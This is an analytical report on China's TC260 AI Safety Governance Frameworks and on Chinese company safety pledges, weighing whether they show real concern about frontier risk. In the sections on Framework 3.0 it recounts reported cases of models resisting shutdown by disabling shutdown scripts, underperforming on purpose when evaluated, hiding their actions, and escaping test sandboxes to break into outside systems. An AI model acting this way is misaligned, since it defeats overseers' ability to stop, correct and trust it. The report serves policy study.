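# What Chinese AI safety frameworks and company pledges show about concern over frontier AI risk

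## Who issues these documents, and what force do they have?

In September 2024 a Chinese technical committee called TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the dangers of AI along with suggested countermeasures. It published Framework 2.0 in September 2025 and Framework 3.0 in September 2026. Seventeen Chinese AI companies have signed the AI Safety Commitments, which a Chinese industry alliance called the AIIA organised in December 2024. One of them, the start-up Zhipu, had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

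Much of this material concerns everyday problems such as leaked data, biased algorithms and faked videos. Foreign readers have paid most attention to the passages on frontier risk, meaning severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, for example through help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. One scenario in the Framework is self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human help. These readers want to know whether the people who write and sign such passages are actually worried.

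Statements alone may not show whether an issuer is worried about frontier AI risk. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up or being bound by it. A costly signal is an act that someone without the stated concern would be unlikely to take, because it is expensive or binding. The strength of either as evidence depends on how many times more likely a worried actor is to do it than an unworried one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried committee would publish a warning nine times in ten and an indifferent one six times in ten. Publication then raises the odds that the committee is worried by a factor of only 1.5. If a worried company would delay a profitable model three times in ten and an indifferent one once in a hundred, a delay raises the odds that the company is worried by a factor of 30.

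This report refers throughout to two camps in the foreign debate. China hawks prioritize winning the AI competition with China and doubt its safety promises. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations shares that doubt. In *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Hürriyet Daily News quoted McGuire calling China's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments "low", though McGuire also expects the long-term risks to require cooperation. Cooperation advocates think agreement with China on frontier risk is possible and worth pursuing. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) hoped that companies in both countries could agree on safeguards before their governments did.

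### The internet regulator and its standards committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It dates from 2014 and belongs to both the Communist Party and the government, an arrangement Chinese officials describe as one organisation with two nameplates. It began by policing online content. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that the CAC has since taken on cybersecurity, data policy and many other internet-related issues. Sheehan adds that it has limited in-house expertise on the technical and legal details of AI, so it relies on outside experts and may consult more than a hundred of them on a single regulation.

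TC260, or National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is one of the places where such outsiders meet. It dates from 2002 and formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. *全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee) (TC260)*, a United Nations database entry from UNIDIR, lists that body as its parent or related agency. Such national committees are not legal persons. They plan, draft and review standards, and their members come from producers, users, consumers and public bodies, according to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide for would-be members from the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation.

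In practice the CAC steers TC260. A CAC chief engineer has served as the committee's vice chairman, according to USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao*, and Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) places TC260 under the CAC. It also places CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, under the CAC. CNCERT-CC handles serious cyber incidents and released Framework 2.0 jointly with TC260. The title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists only TC260 as issuer. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions the CAC's guidance and names two drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, but not CNCERT-CC.

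Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0 list research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Because the text came from this coalition and had the regulator's approval, it is decent evidence of what Chinese technical experts consider respectable to worry about. It is weaker evidence of the CAC's own priorities, and weaker still of the party leadership's. English-language coverage tends to omit this distinction. For example, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited Framework 3.0 to "the Chinese government".

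### The industry ministry and its alliance

The company pledges come from a different part of the state. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees a research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) in practice, though not formally. Several ministries had the alliance set up in 2017, and its members include both private and state-owned firms. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes it as one of many alliances through which the Chinese leadership brings companies, universities and local governments into its AI strategy.

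The AIIA commitments are more closely tied to government than a trade association's code of conduct would be in most Western countries. Singer thinks the ministry's backing gives them particular weight, since Chinese industry initiatives usually stay close to government priorities. A company may take more care over a promise that its ministry is watching, but it may also have signed because the ministry's academy asked, which would make its signature weaker evidence of concern about risk.

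The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments at the second in a series of international AI summits. No Chinese body was involved in issuing them, and most of the original signatories were Western companies. Zhipu was the only Chinese firm to sign at the summit, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached others beforehand.

### From law to pledge

Chinese documents on AI differ greatly in force, and their English titles often don't show this. Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, have the most force. China has no general AI law, and its legislature dropped one from its 2025 agenda, according to China Briefing. Regulations rank below laws. English-language writers use the word "regulations" for both the State Council's decrees and the rules of individual ministries and the CAC. Ministries and the CAC issue most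 of China's binding AI rules.

Only some standards are legally binding. Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (Standardization Law, 2017), "Mandatory standards must be implemented", while the state merely "encourages adoption" of recommended ones (English version from AppInChina). Mandatory national standards carry the prefix GB and recommended ones GB/T. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* covers four generative AI standards that took effect in 2025, of which only the one on labelling AI-made content is mandatory.

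| Kind of document | Who issues it | Must companies comply? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Standardization Law |
| Regulation | State Council, ministries, CAC | Yes | 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Yes | 2025 standard on labelling AI content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | No, though the state encourages it | Three generative AI standards of 2025 |
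| Technical document | A committee such as TC260 | No | The Framework, all three versions |
| Industry pledge | An alliance or group of companies | No | AIIA commitments |

The Seoul commitments have no rank in the Chinese system, but they belong on the bottom row with the AIIA's because neither set is binding. The Framework isn't binding either, so a company that ignores it or breaks either set of commitments violates no Chinese law merely by doing so. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which is also guidance that companies are free to disregard.

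### How a non-binding text can turn into a rule

Analysts still read these papers closely, because Chinese regulators have used non-binding documents to try out ideas for binding ones. The best-documented case began in early 2019, when the CAC was worried about news apps whose algorithms chose what people read and about deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. It asked the AIIA to set up a committee on AI and online content, led by CAICT.

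The committee drafted an "industry self-discipline pledge" on recommendation algorithms. Its signatories promised to keep users' data safe, leave users free to choose and promote a "positive and healthy" online culture. The committee also wrote technical requirements, which by 2020 had become a certificate that the AIIA offered to news apps. Sheehan notes that such certificates do not give companies full legal protection, but help them guess where regulation is heading and sell to government buyers. On deepfakes, the committee only collected examples of software and worked on ways to test detection tools.

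In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put both subjects on its list of internet issues needing legislation, and binding rules followed. The CAC and three other agencies signed the regulation on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021. The regulation on "deep synthesis", the official term that replaced deepfakes, came in November 2022. Parts of the algorithm regulation resemble the pledge. Companies had promised to respect the right to choose, and the regulation gave users a legal right to switch recommendations off. It also imposed a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", similar to the pledge's language about a "positive and healthy" culture.

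Accounts differ on how much the pledge contributed. Singer writes that the AIIA's recommendations "formed the foundation" for both sets of rules. Sheehan's far more detailed account supports a smaller claim, that the committee let the CAC learn about the technology and try out possible interventions, and gave outsiders a preview. Other influences were at least as visible. A clause protecting delivery drivers from punishing schedules traces to a 2020 magazine exposé, and the term "deep synthesis" came from a report by the technology company Tencent.

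More important for frontier risk, the regulator wanted rules before the pledge existed. State media had attacked the news app Toutiao over its algorithms in 2017, and the CAC had app stores block downloads of it for three weeks in 2018. The party had long wanted to control online content, and it had a powerful agency to do so. The precedent makes it plausible that a Chinese pledge will become law when the authorities already care about its subject, but it is not evidence that they care about runaway AI.

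New America's *Translation* (2019) records that the AIIA released a draft "Joint Pledge" on AI in general on 31 May 2019. This appears to be a separate document from the one on algorithms. In the full English text, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), companies pledge to ensure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid "the negative effects of loss of system control". The draft contains no penalties. Chinese companies were using the language of lost control five years before the AIIA commitments, when AI systems were much less capable. That is some reason not to treat the phrase alone as a response to frontier models.

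Frameworks can also lead to standards through a more routine process. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after Framework 1.0. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that after Framework 2.0, which sorted AI risks into five levels, TC260 invited experts to help write a national standard on grading AI applications. In China Briefing's view, regulators could later attach binding duties to the resulting draft. Industry groups can also start the process. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, Tang Ning of a cybersecurity industry alliance says such groups can turn their members' experience into group standards, and even sector or national ones.

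The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, suggests that the yearly updates to the Framework helped the CAC stay influential after its rules on generative AI, when it was in no hurry to issue more binding law. If that is right, some of the Framework's growth reflects the agency's interest in keeping its influence, whatever its officials think of the risks.

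### Anquan and shikong

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may have in mind a model that escapes its developers' control, a hacker who steals data, or a chatbot that discusses forbidden politics. Sheehan and Singer warn that this ambiguity blurs the line between extreme risks and a much wider range of security issues. DigiChina translates the word as "secure/safe", and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* keeps both words in the title. *China* (2024), from the compliance news service DataGuidance, calls Framework 1.0 a "safety" framework in its headline and a "Security" framework in the text.

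*Shikong* (失控) is usually translated as "loss of control". In this report, that means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, but the Chinese word is much broader. The law scholar Li Qiang found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature when writing the entry in *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Li's proposed definition applies either when a system stops working according to set rules or human wishes or when people lose the ability to manage it, so an ordinary malfunction could qualify. TC260's Framework 3.0 uses the word just as broadly, both in a principle about keeping AI under human control at all times and in a passage on groups of robots in warehouses and factories, where the *shikong* of a single machine might set off a chain of accidents.

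The English translation of Framework 2.0 can mislead readers about which risks involve AI escaping human control. The risk heading "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons covers terrorists who use AI to learn how to build such weapons, while the AI does what its users ask. The Chinese version of that heading contains *shikong*. The heading about AI escaping human control instead uses *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "breaking away from human control", which the English version also renders as a loss of control ("loss of human control"). Anyone who searches the Chinese risk headings for *shikong* will therefore find the weapons risk but miss the risk of AI escaping human control.

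## What do the government frameworks say about AI escaping human control?

All three versions of the Framework warn that AI might escape human control, but TC260 has changed how it describes the danger and what it proposes to do about it. In 2024 the warning was one sentence at the end of a long list. In 2025 the committee added a governing principle and emergency controls. In 2026 it described models that had not shut down when told to or had escaped their test environments, and it classed such behaviour as a defect of the models themselves.

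| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | AI may acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | AI may break away from human control; some models have already resisted shutdown |
| Place among the risks | Last of 26, under "ethical risks" | "Derivative" risks to society | Derivative risks, plus a new entry under inherent model risks |
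| Measures on control | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human final authority, circuit breakers, one-click control | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response; appendix on AI agents |
| Risk grading | Proposed, but without defined grades | Five grades based on three factors | The same three factors |
| Shared guidelines on catastrophic risk | None | Called for | To be "actively studied" |

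### Framework 1.0: a warning without a matching remedy

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, the last of which is AI becoming uncontrollable. Thirteen are "inherent" to the technology, such as biased algorithms and poisoned training data. The framework divides the other thirteen, which come from how people apply AI, into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. It puts uncontrollable AI under ethical risks, after discrimination and AI's effects on the traditional social order, such as changing views on employment, fertility and education.

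The framework's official English version says "there is a risk of AI autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking external power and "attempting to seize control from humans". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, is closer to the more cautious Chinese text. It says such developments "could not be ruled out", "creating a risk of competing with humans for control".

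The Chinese wording, "could not be ruled out", means only that the probability is above zero, while "there is a risk" in the official English sounds like an assessment that someone has made. The English also lists seizing control alongside acquiring resources and self-replication. In the Chinese, those other steps might lead to competition for control, and "competing" is a milder word than "seizing". Both versions describe the same scenario, but a foreign reader who cites the official English as a sign of alarm is relying on a stronger sentence than the one Chinese officials and companies read.

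The sentence attracted attention abroad in the week of the release, when China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) singled it out from "a host of AI-based risks". TC260 itself did not indicate that it considered this risk more important than the other 25. It also didn't say that it had ordered the list by importance, so the risk's place at the end is weak evidence of how important TC260 considered it.

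Framework 1.0 ends with a table that matches each risk to one or more technical countermeasures. It lists only one for uncontrollable AI, which is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical infrastructure and public health, should have efficient emergency management and control measures. It lists the same measure for AI's effects on the social order, and three measures for cognitive warfare, meaning the use of AI for propaganda and for shaping public opinion.

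Emergency controls of this kind are not well suited to the danger. They would let the operator of a power grid or a hospital cut off an AI system that malfunctions there. But a model that copies itself to outside servers might well start doing so at the company that trains or tests it, and a switch at the hospital would not stop the copies. The measure makes more sense for an ordinary breakdown, which Chinese writers may also call *shikong*. It looks as if the drafters in 2024 adopted a scenario already common in international discussion without working out how to respond to it.

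Some other passages come closer to addressing loss of control. Developers should find reliable alignment algorithms (methods for making a model's behaviour match human values) and test models in sandboxes (computing environments cut off from the outside). Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities, and there should be emergency plans and drills. But the instruction to keep AI under human control is in the guidelines for users in key sectors. None of the ten guidelines for developers includes it or covers testing whether a model can copy itself or evade supervision.

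On weapons, TC260 was more specific even in 2024. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skills that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In response, companies should remove features that people might abuse, trace how customers use their systems, and keep sensitive weapons data out of training. A company could begin doing all of that the next morning. (The table attaches the rule on training data to data risks and not to the weapons risk, so the matching was imperfect here too.)

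### Framework 2.0: a principle and an off switch

The preface to Framework 2.0 describes the previous year's technical breakthroughs as "beyond expectation". According to the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the drafters had in mind the arrival of strong reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and the release of efficient small models that anyone could download, which made AI much easier to deploy.

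TC260 now added a trigger to its scenario. In Jiang's translation, it "cannot be excluded" that AI will go through "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" and then acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The hedge and the later steps were already there in 2024. If abilities can jump without notice, a regulator that waits for early signs may never see any, so it needs to have controls in place beforehand.

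Framework 2.0 also moved the warning about AI escaping human control into a new third category, "derivative" risks, which covers AI's effects on society at large. The category also includes falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots. The move does not clearly give the warning higher priority, and Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the framework. They expect the party to keep putting control of politically sensitive content first, as it has in its binding AI rules so far, though they also see the text as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale risks.

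The more important changes were outside the risk list. TC260 added a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, to the four in Framework 1.0. It also added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, which begins with human control. There, TC260 recommended a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For loss of control, it proposed "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for use in "extreme situations".

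A circuit breaker, in the usual sense, cuts a system off automatically when some measurement passes a limit. One-click control lets a person stop the system with a single command. These were the first measures in the Framework to address AI escaping human control directly, because they act on the AI system rather than on the hospital or ministry using it. They are a real improvement on 2024, but they leave three problems, two of which are visible in what TC260 wrote a year later.

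First, a circuit breaker needs a number or an event to trip it, and "extreme situations" specifies neither. Second, a stop command reaches only copies of a model that the operator still controls. Chinese developers publish many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it, and nobody could switch off every copy. In Framework 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models and that nobody can update or repair every copy.

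The third problem is that the model may interfere with the off switch. Framework 3.0 mentions models that rewrote or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. A developer can reduce this risk by putting the switch where the model has no access, such as on separate hardware or in an account with different permissions. "One-click control" is much more useful if it means a switch of this kind than if it means a command sent to the model.

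Framework 2.0 also expands the passage on weapons, explaining how a model might help a terrorist. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents to help it answer. Without effective controls, extremists could use these abilities to obtain weapons know-how, which would weaken existing arms control. Sheehan and Singer describe this as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training data includes knowledge with military uses.

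One of the remedies they quote, excluding sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, was already in Framework 1.0 in almost the same words. TC260 had improved its understanding of the risk without much changing this remedy, which addresses only half of the problem the drafters had just described. A model can still use retrieval to find a dangerous document that it never saw in training.

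### Grades of risk, and shared rules for catastrophes

Framework 1.0 called for grading AI systems but did not specify the grades. In Framework 2.0, TC260 set out five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC explains that the grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. TC260 kept these three factors in 2026.

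The scheme suits products already in use. A diagnostic system in thousands of hospitals would rate high for both its setting and its scale, even if it were not especially intelligent. A new model inside a laboratory has no patients, customers or sector, so only its intelligence could give it a high grade. Yet several of the dangers in the self-replication scenario could arise at that stage. The scheme could cover them if high enough intelligence alone qualified a model for the top grade. But the drafters expected sector regulators to adapt the grades to their own fields, and no sector regulator is clearly responsible for an unreleased general-purpose model. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

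TC260 also began to write about catastrophic risk in general. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes its call for "consensus-based guidelines" on the subject. That paper dates from November 2025 and Framework 1.0 contains no such call, so the committee must have introduced it in Framework 2.0. Readers of the 2026 version could easily mistake the call for a reaction to that summer's AI incidents, but it predates them.

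The Chinese text of Framework 3.0 promises to "actively study" guidelines of this kind, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify who would write them. The promise appears among many other aims in the opening paragraph on principles. A separate principle on international cooperation mentions the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, as a suitable platform for aligning countries' rules and standards. A government could adopt this wording because it fears a catastrophe or because it wants a leading role in writing international rules.

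### Framework 3.0: from a future scenario to present behaviour

Framework 3.0 introduces a new theme in its preface, that AI has gone from "answering questions" to "executing tasks" and that risks in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world. It also says AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively, so that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build something better still. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

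This time an English version is weaker than the Chinese. In the summary printed with the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), the drafters warn that AI "may show" such a trend. The Chinese verb phrase, *yi xianxian chu* (已显现出), means that the trend has already appeared. The Chinese text leaves open whether people will lose control. This is the strongest factual claim about frontier risk in the opening pages, though the preface recommends only watchfulness.

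The largest change is in the list of inherent risks. Under model safety, next to invented facts and malicious prompts, TC260 added an entry called "behaviour deviating from expectations". According to the entry, a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and external resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do and refuse users' instructions.

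A box below this entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models were ordered to shut down but altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others exploited weaknesses in a test environment, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour creates new difficulties for controlling and interrupting models and for trusting the results of safety tests.

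They name no developers. The last example fits a July 2026 incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Straits Times also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a British government institute's testing sandbox that August.

The new entry's inclusion of the incidents is weak evidence of concern, because they were public knowledge and a committee whose job is to update a list of AI risks every year could hardly have left them out. The way TC260 classified them is somewhat better evidence. It could have presented them as failures of foreign companies, which would have suited Chinese diplomacy, but it chose to describe a weakness of AI models in general, which includes Chinese models.

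Whether a risk is inherent or derivative also affects who has to act on it. The developer is the obvious party to find and fix deception and unauthorised access if they are flaws in a model, but no particular company has to act on AI's escape from human control if it is a possible effect on society in the distant future. One step of the 2024 scenario, in which AI acquires outside resources on its own, has moved towards the inherent kind. Framework 1.0 treats it as a future possibility, while Framework 3.0 treats it as something current models may do.

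The other parts of the scenario, self-replication, self-awareness and the search for power, do not appear in the new entry or elsewhere in the list of inherent risks. Framework 2.0 listed them as derivative risks. The introduction to the 2026 risk list still places AI's escape from human control among the derivative risks, as something that "may even" occur. The official translation calls this category "secondary" in the heading of the risk section and "derivative" in the heading of the matching countermeasures, which may confuse English readers.

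Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools and other software, get far more space. An appendix on managing their risks fills nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese version, while the countermeasures for all derivative risks together take up about a page. Some of the material on agents directly concerns frontier risk. The part on cyberattacks describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms the intention to attack a computer system and then does so. It adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks in research and tests.

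Much of the rest is standard computer security. The section on agent safety covers stolen or excessive permissions, misunderstood or hijacked goals, poisoned tools, and false or stolen memories. A bank that lets an agent move money would need to worry about these problems whether or not it worried about machines competing with humans for control. So the number of pages on agents is a poor measure of how worried TC260 is about frontier risk, although many of the precautions, such as tight limits on permissions, would help with both ordinary security and frontier risk.

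### The same principle with new wording

TC260 kept the principle on preventing loss of control in 2026 but gave it a more immediate focus. According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor who wrote a commentary for the CAC's website, had explained the 2025 principle as protection against runaway risks to human survival. In Framework 3.0, the first example under the principle is agents whose behaviour gets out of control. Human survival appears under a different principle, where TC260 promises timely measures against risks to individuals' rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development". The corresponding sentence in Framework 1.0 listed only the first three.

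The principle now also calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. This list comes almost word for word from a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a US institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, quotes Xi asking for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". A committee under the CAC would probably repeat such a list two months later whatever its members thought, so the passage is weak evidence of their own views. The principle's title is better evidence, because TC260 adopted it ten months before the speech.

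Li Yangchun, an official at one of the bodies that drafted Framework 3.0, told state television that the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same CNR report, Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology centre, said that regular professional testing was still lacking for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and models' safety guardrails. These tests are basic, so if they are not yet routine, tests for deception or hidden abilities probably aren't either.

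Outside checks would also face the problem the drafters describe in their box. A model that recognises an evaluation and underperforms can mislead the company, the third party and the regulator in turn. More inspectors won't help much if they all use tests the model can recognise. Evaluators would need other methods as well, such as watching models in ordinary use or examining their internal workings.

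TC260 has become stricter about open models too. In Framework 2.0 it proposed only that developers assess more carefully how flaws spread from open models to the products built on them. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reposted state television interview, the presenter says that Framework 3.0 names prohibited acts and draws red lines for people who download and use open models. These limits apply to users and do not specify when a model is too dangerous for a developer to publish.

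### What changed, and what is still missing

The most substantial changes are those that assign new tasks. The 2025 version calls for developers and operators to build control mechanisms, which Framework 1.0 mentioned only for key sectors. The 2026 entry on deviating behaviour lists what developers should look for. If TC260 turns either into a standard, a tester could check whether a company has complied.

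Most of the other changes are in emphasis, including the "leap" in intelligence, the reference to human survival, the call to study guidelines (without saying who should) and the vigilance about self-improvement. A company could agree with all of these passages without changing what it does.

The risk lists also mix very different kinds of concern. The 2024 and 2026 lists both include, under the inherent safety risks of AI, the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This is a complaint about US policy, and it is in the same category as models that deceive their evaluators. So being listed doesn't show how much the drafters worry about a risk.

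The warnings would be much more concrete with a capability threshold, which is a defined level of ability at which a developer must act. For example, a rule might bar a company from releasing a model that copies itself to another server in a controlled test until the company can show that its safeguards prevent this. Such a rule needs a test, a result that counts as failure and an action that follows.

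Framework 1.0 sets no condition under which a developer should stop training a model or keep it from the public. The closest it comes is a proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities "have reached a certain threshold", but it gives no figure for the threshold and no way to measure it. Systems that reached it would have to be registered and adequately protected throughout their life, so even a very dangerous model could go ahead once it met those requirements. The framework also allows a company to cut off service early, but the reason it gives is misuse by customers.

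Framework 3.0 does not say which test result would count as failing, either in its principle on loss of control or in its entry on deviating behaviour. Without that, every developer can claim to meet the goal of keeping AI "always under human control". The framework also describes a model that hides its abilities from evaluators, but does not say what a company should do if it discovers one. The company could retrain the model, report it to the CAC, delay the release or delete the weights, and some of these choices would cost far more than others.

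A stopping rule would also force TC260 to make a choice it has so far avoided. In 2026, as in 2024, it puts the innovative development of AI first and calls preventing risks both the starting point and the goal of governance. It can pursue both aims as long as each safeguard does little to hinder development. If it set a threshold that a leading Chinese model might fail, it would have to say which aim it would compromise.

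## What did Chinese AI companies promise?

In May 2024, four months before Framework 1.0, Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within limits. TC260 has avoided this kind of stopping rule. Two more Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025. The AIIA commitments have many more Chinese signatories but contain no stopping rule.

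### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. In its press release, the UK government highlighted the promise to hold back a model in extreme cases and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also made it.

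Each company agreed to publish a safety policy on severe risks before the next summit, in France. An online archive of AI policy documents holds the full text, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In its eight numbered clauses, companies promise the following:

- **I.** They will assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
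- **II.** They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They will explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close each model comes.
- **III.** They will describe how they plan to keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves.
- **IV.** They will set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They will continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
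- **V.** They will keep investing in their ability to do all this.
- **VI.** They will assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.
- **VII.** They will be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or give away too much sensitive commercial information. They will share further details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate.
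- **VIII.** They will explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, if they do at all.

A hypothetical example shows how the first four clauses fit together. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Tests show that its new model can do this, so the company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and tests again. If testers can still get the instructions, the company has to withhold the model. If it had planned to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the filter would be a weak safeguard, because people who run the model themselves can leave it out.

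The promise is weaker than it sounds because the company controls most of these steps. It chooses the threshold and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The text doesn't list the severe risks, so a company could leave loss of control out of its policy. The company may also change its approach later if it publishes the change and its reasons. Still, the text specifies that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold. If a company publishes a clear threshold, outsiders have a way to tell if it breaks its promise, so signing carries a little more risk for the company than issuing a general statement of concern.

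The commitments are also limited to frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model is some months behind the leaders could argue that it has promised nothing about that model. This loophole probably matters more for a Chinese start-up than for OpenAI or Google.

For Zhipu, the "home government" is China's. Under clause II, Zhipu should take that government's advice on thresholds where appropriate, and the thresholds should fit the international agreements China has joined. The text therefore allows for Chinese official oversight, but TC260's frameworks contain no capability thresholds that Zhipu could adopt.

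### Three Chinese names on the Seoul list

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company on the original list of signatories. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records only one later change, on 7 February 2025, when the government added more organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

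MiniMax develops chatbots that play characters and models that handle several kinds of media. 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded, specialises in open-source language models. Both companies joined on a Friday, three days before the Paris summit began. Signatories were supposed to publish their safety policies by the start of the summit, so if that deadline applied to the two companies, they had only a weekend to meet it.

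Singer had hoped in January 2025 that a larger group of Chinese companies would join in Paris. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi K3) are missing from the list. Their absence is only weak evidence that they were unconcerned about frontier risk. A large Chinese company might have hesitated to sign a British and South Korean document whatever it thought of the risks, and by then most of them had a Chinese alternative.

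### What the seventeen companies promised in December 2024

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, dates the AIIA commitments to 24 December 2024. Their seventeen signatories were:

- the technology companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine (the cloud business of ByteDance);
- the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
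- the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and 4Paradigm;
- the security company 360;
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned.

The English list translates legal names literally, so readers may miss some of these companies. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". The list also includes all three Chinese companies from the Seoul list. Moonshot is again absent.

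AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the full text, which contains six promises. In the first, companies agree to put a named leader in charge of AI safety and set up a specialised team. They will manage risks throughout development and deployment, and take "appropriate safety measures" when they make a model open-source. They will also define "realistic safety risk baselines". This is the closest they come to setting a threshold, but they don't say what a baseline should measure or what they would do if a model failed to meet it.

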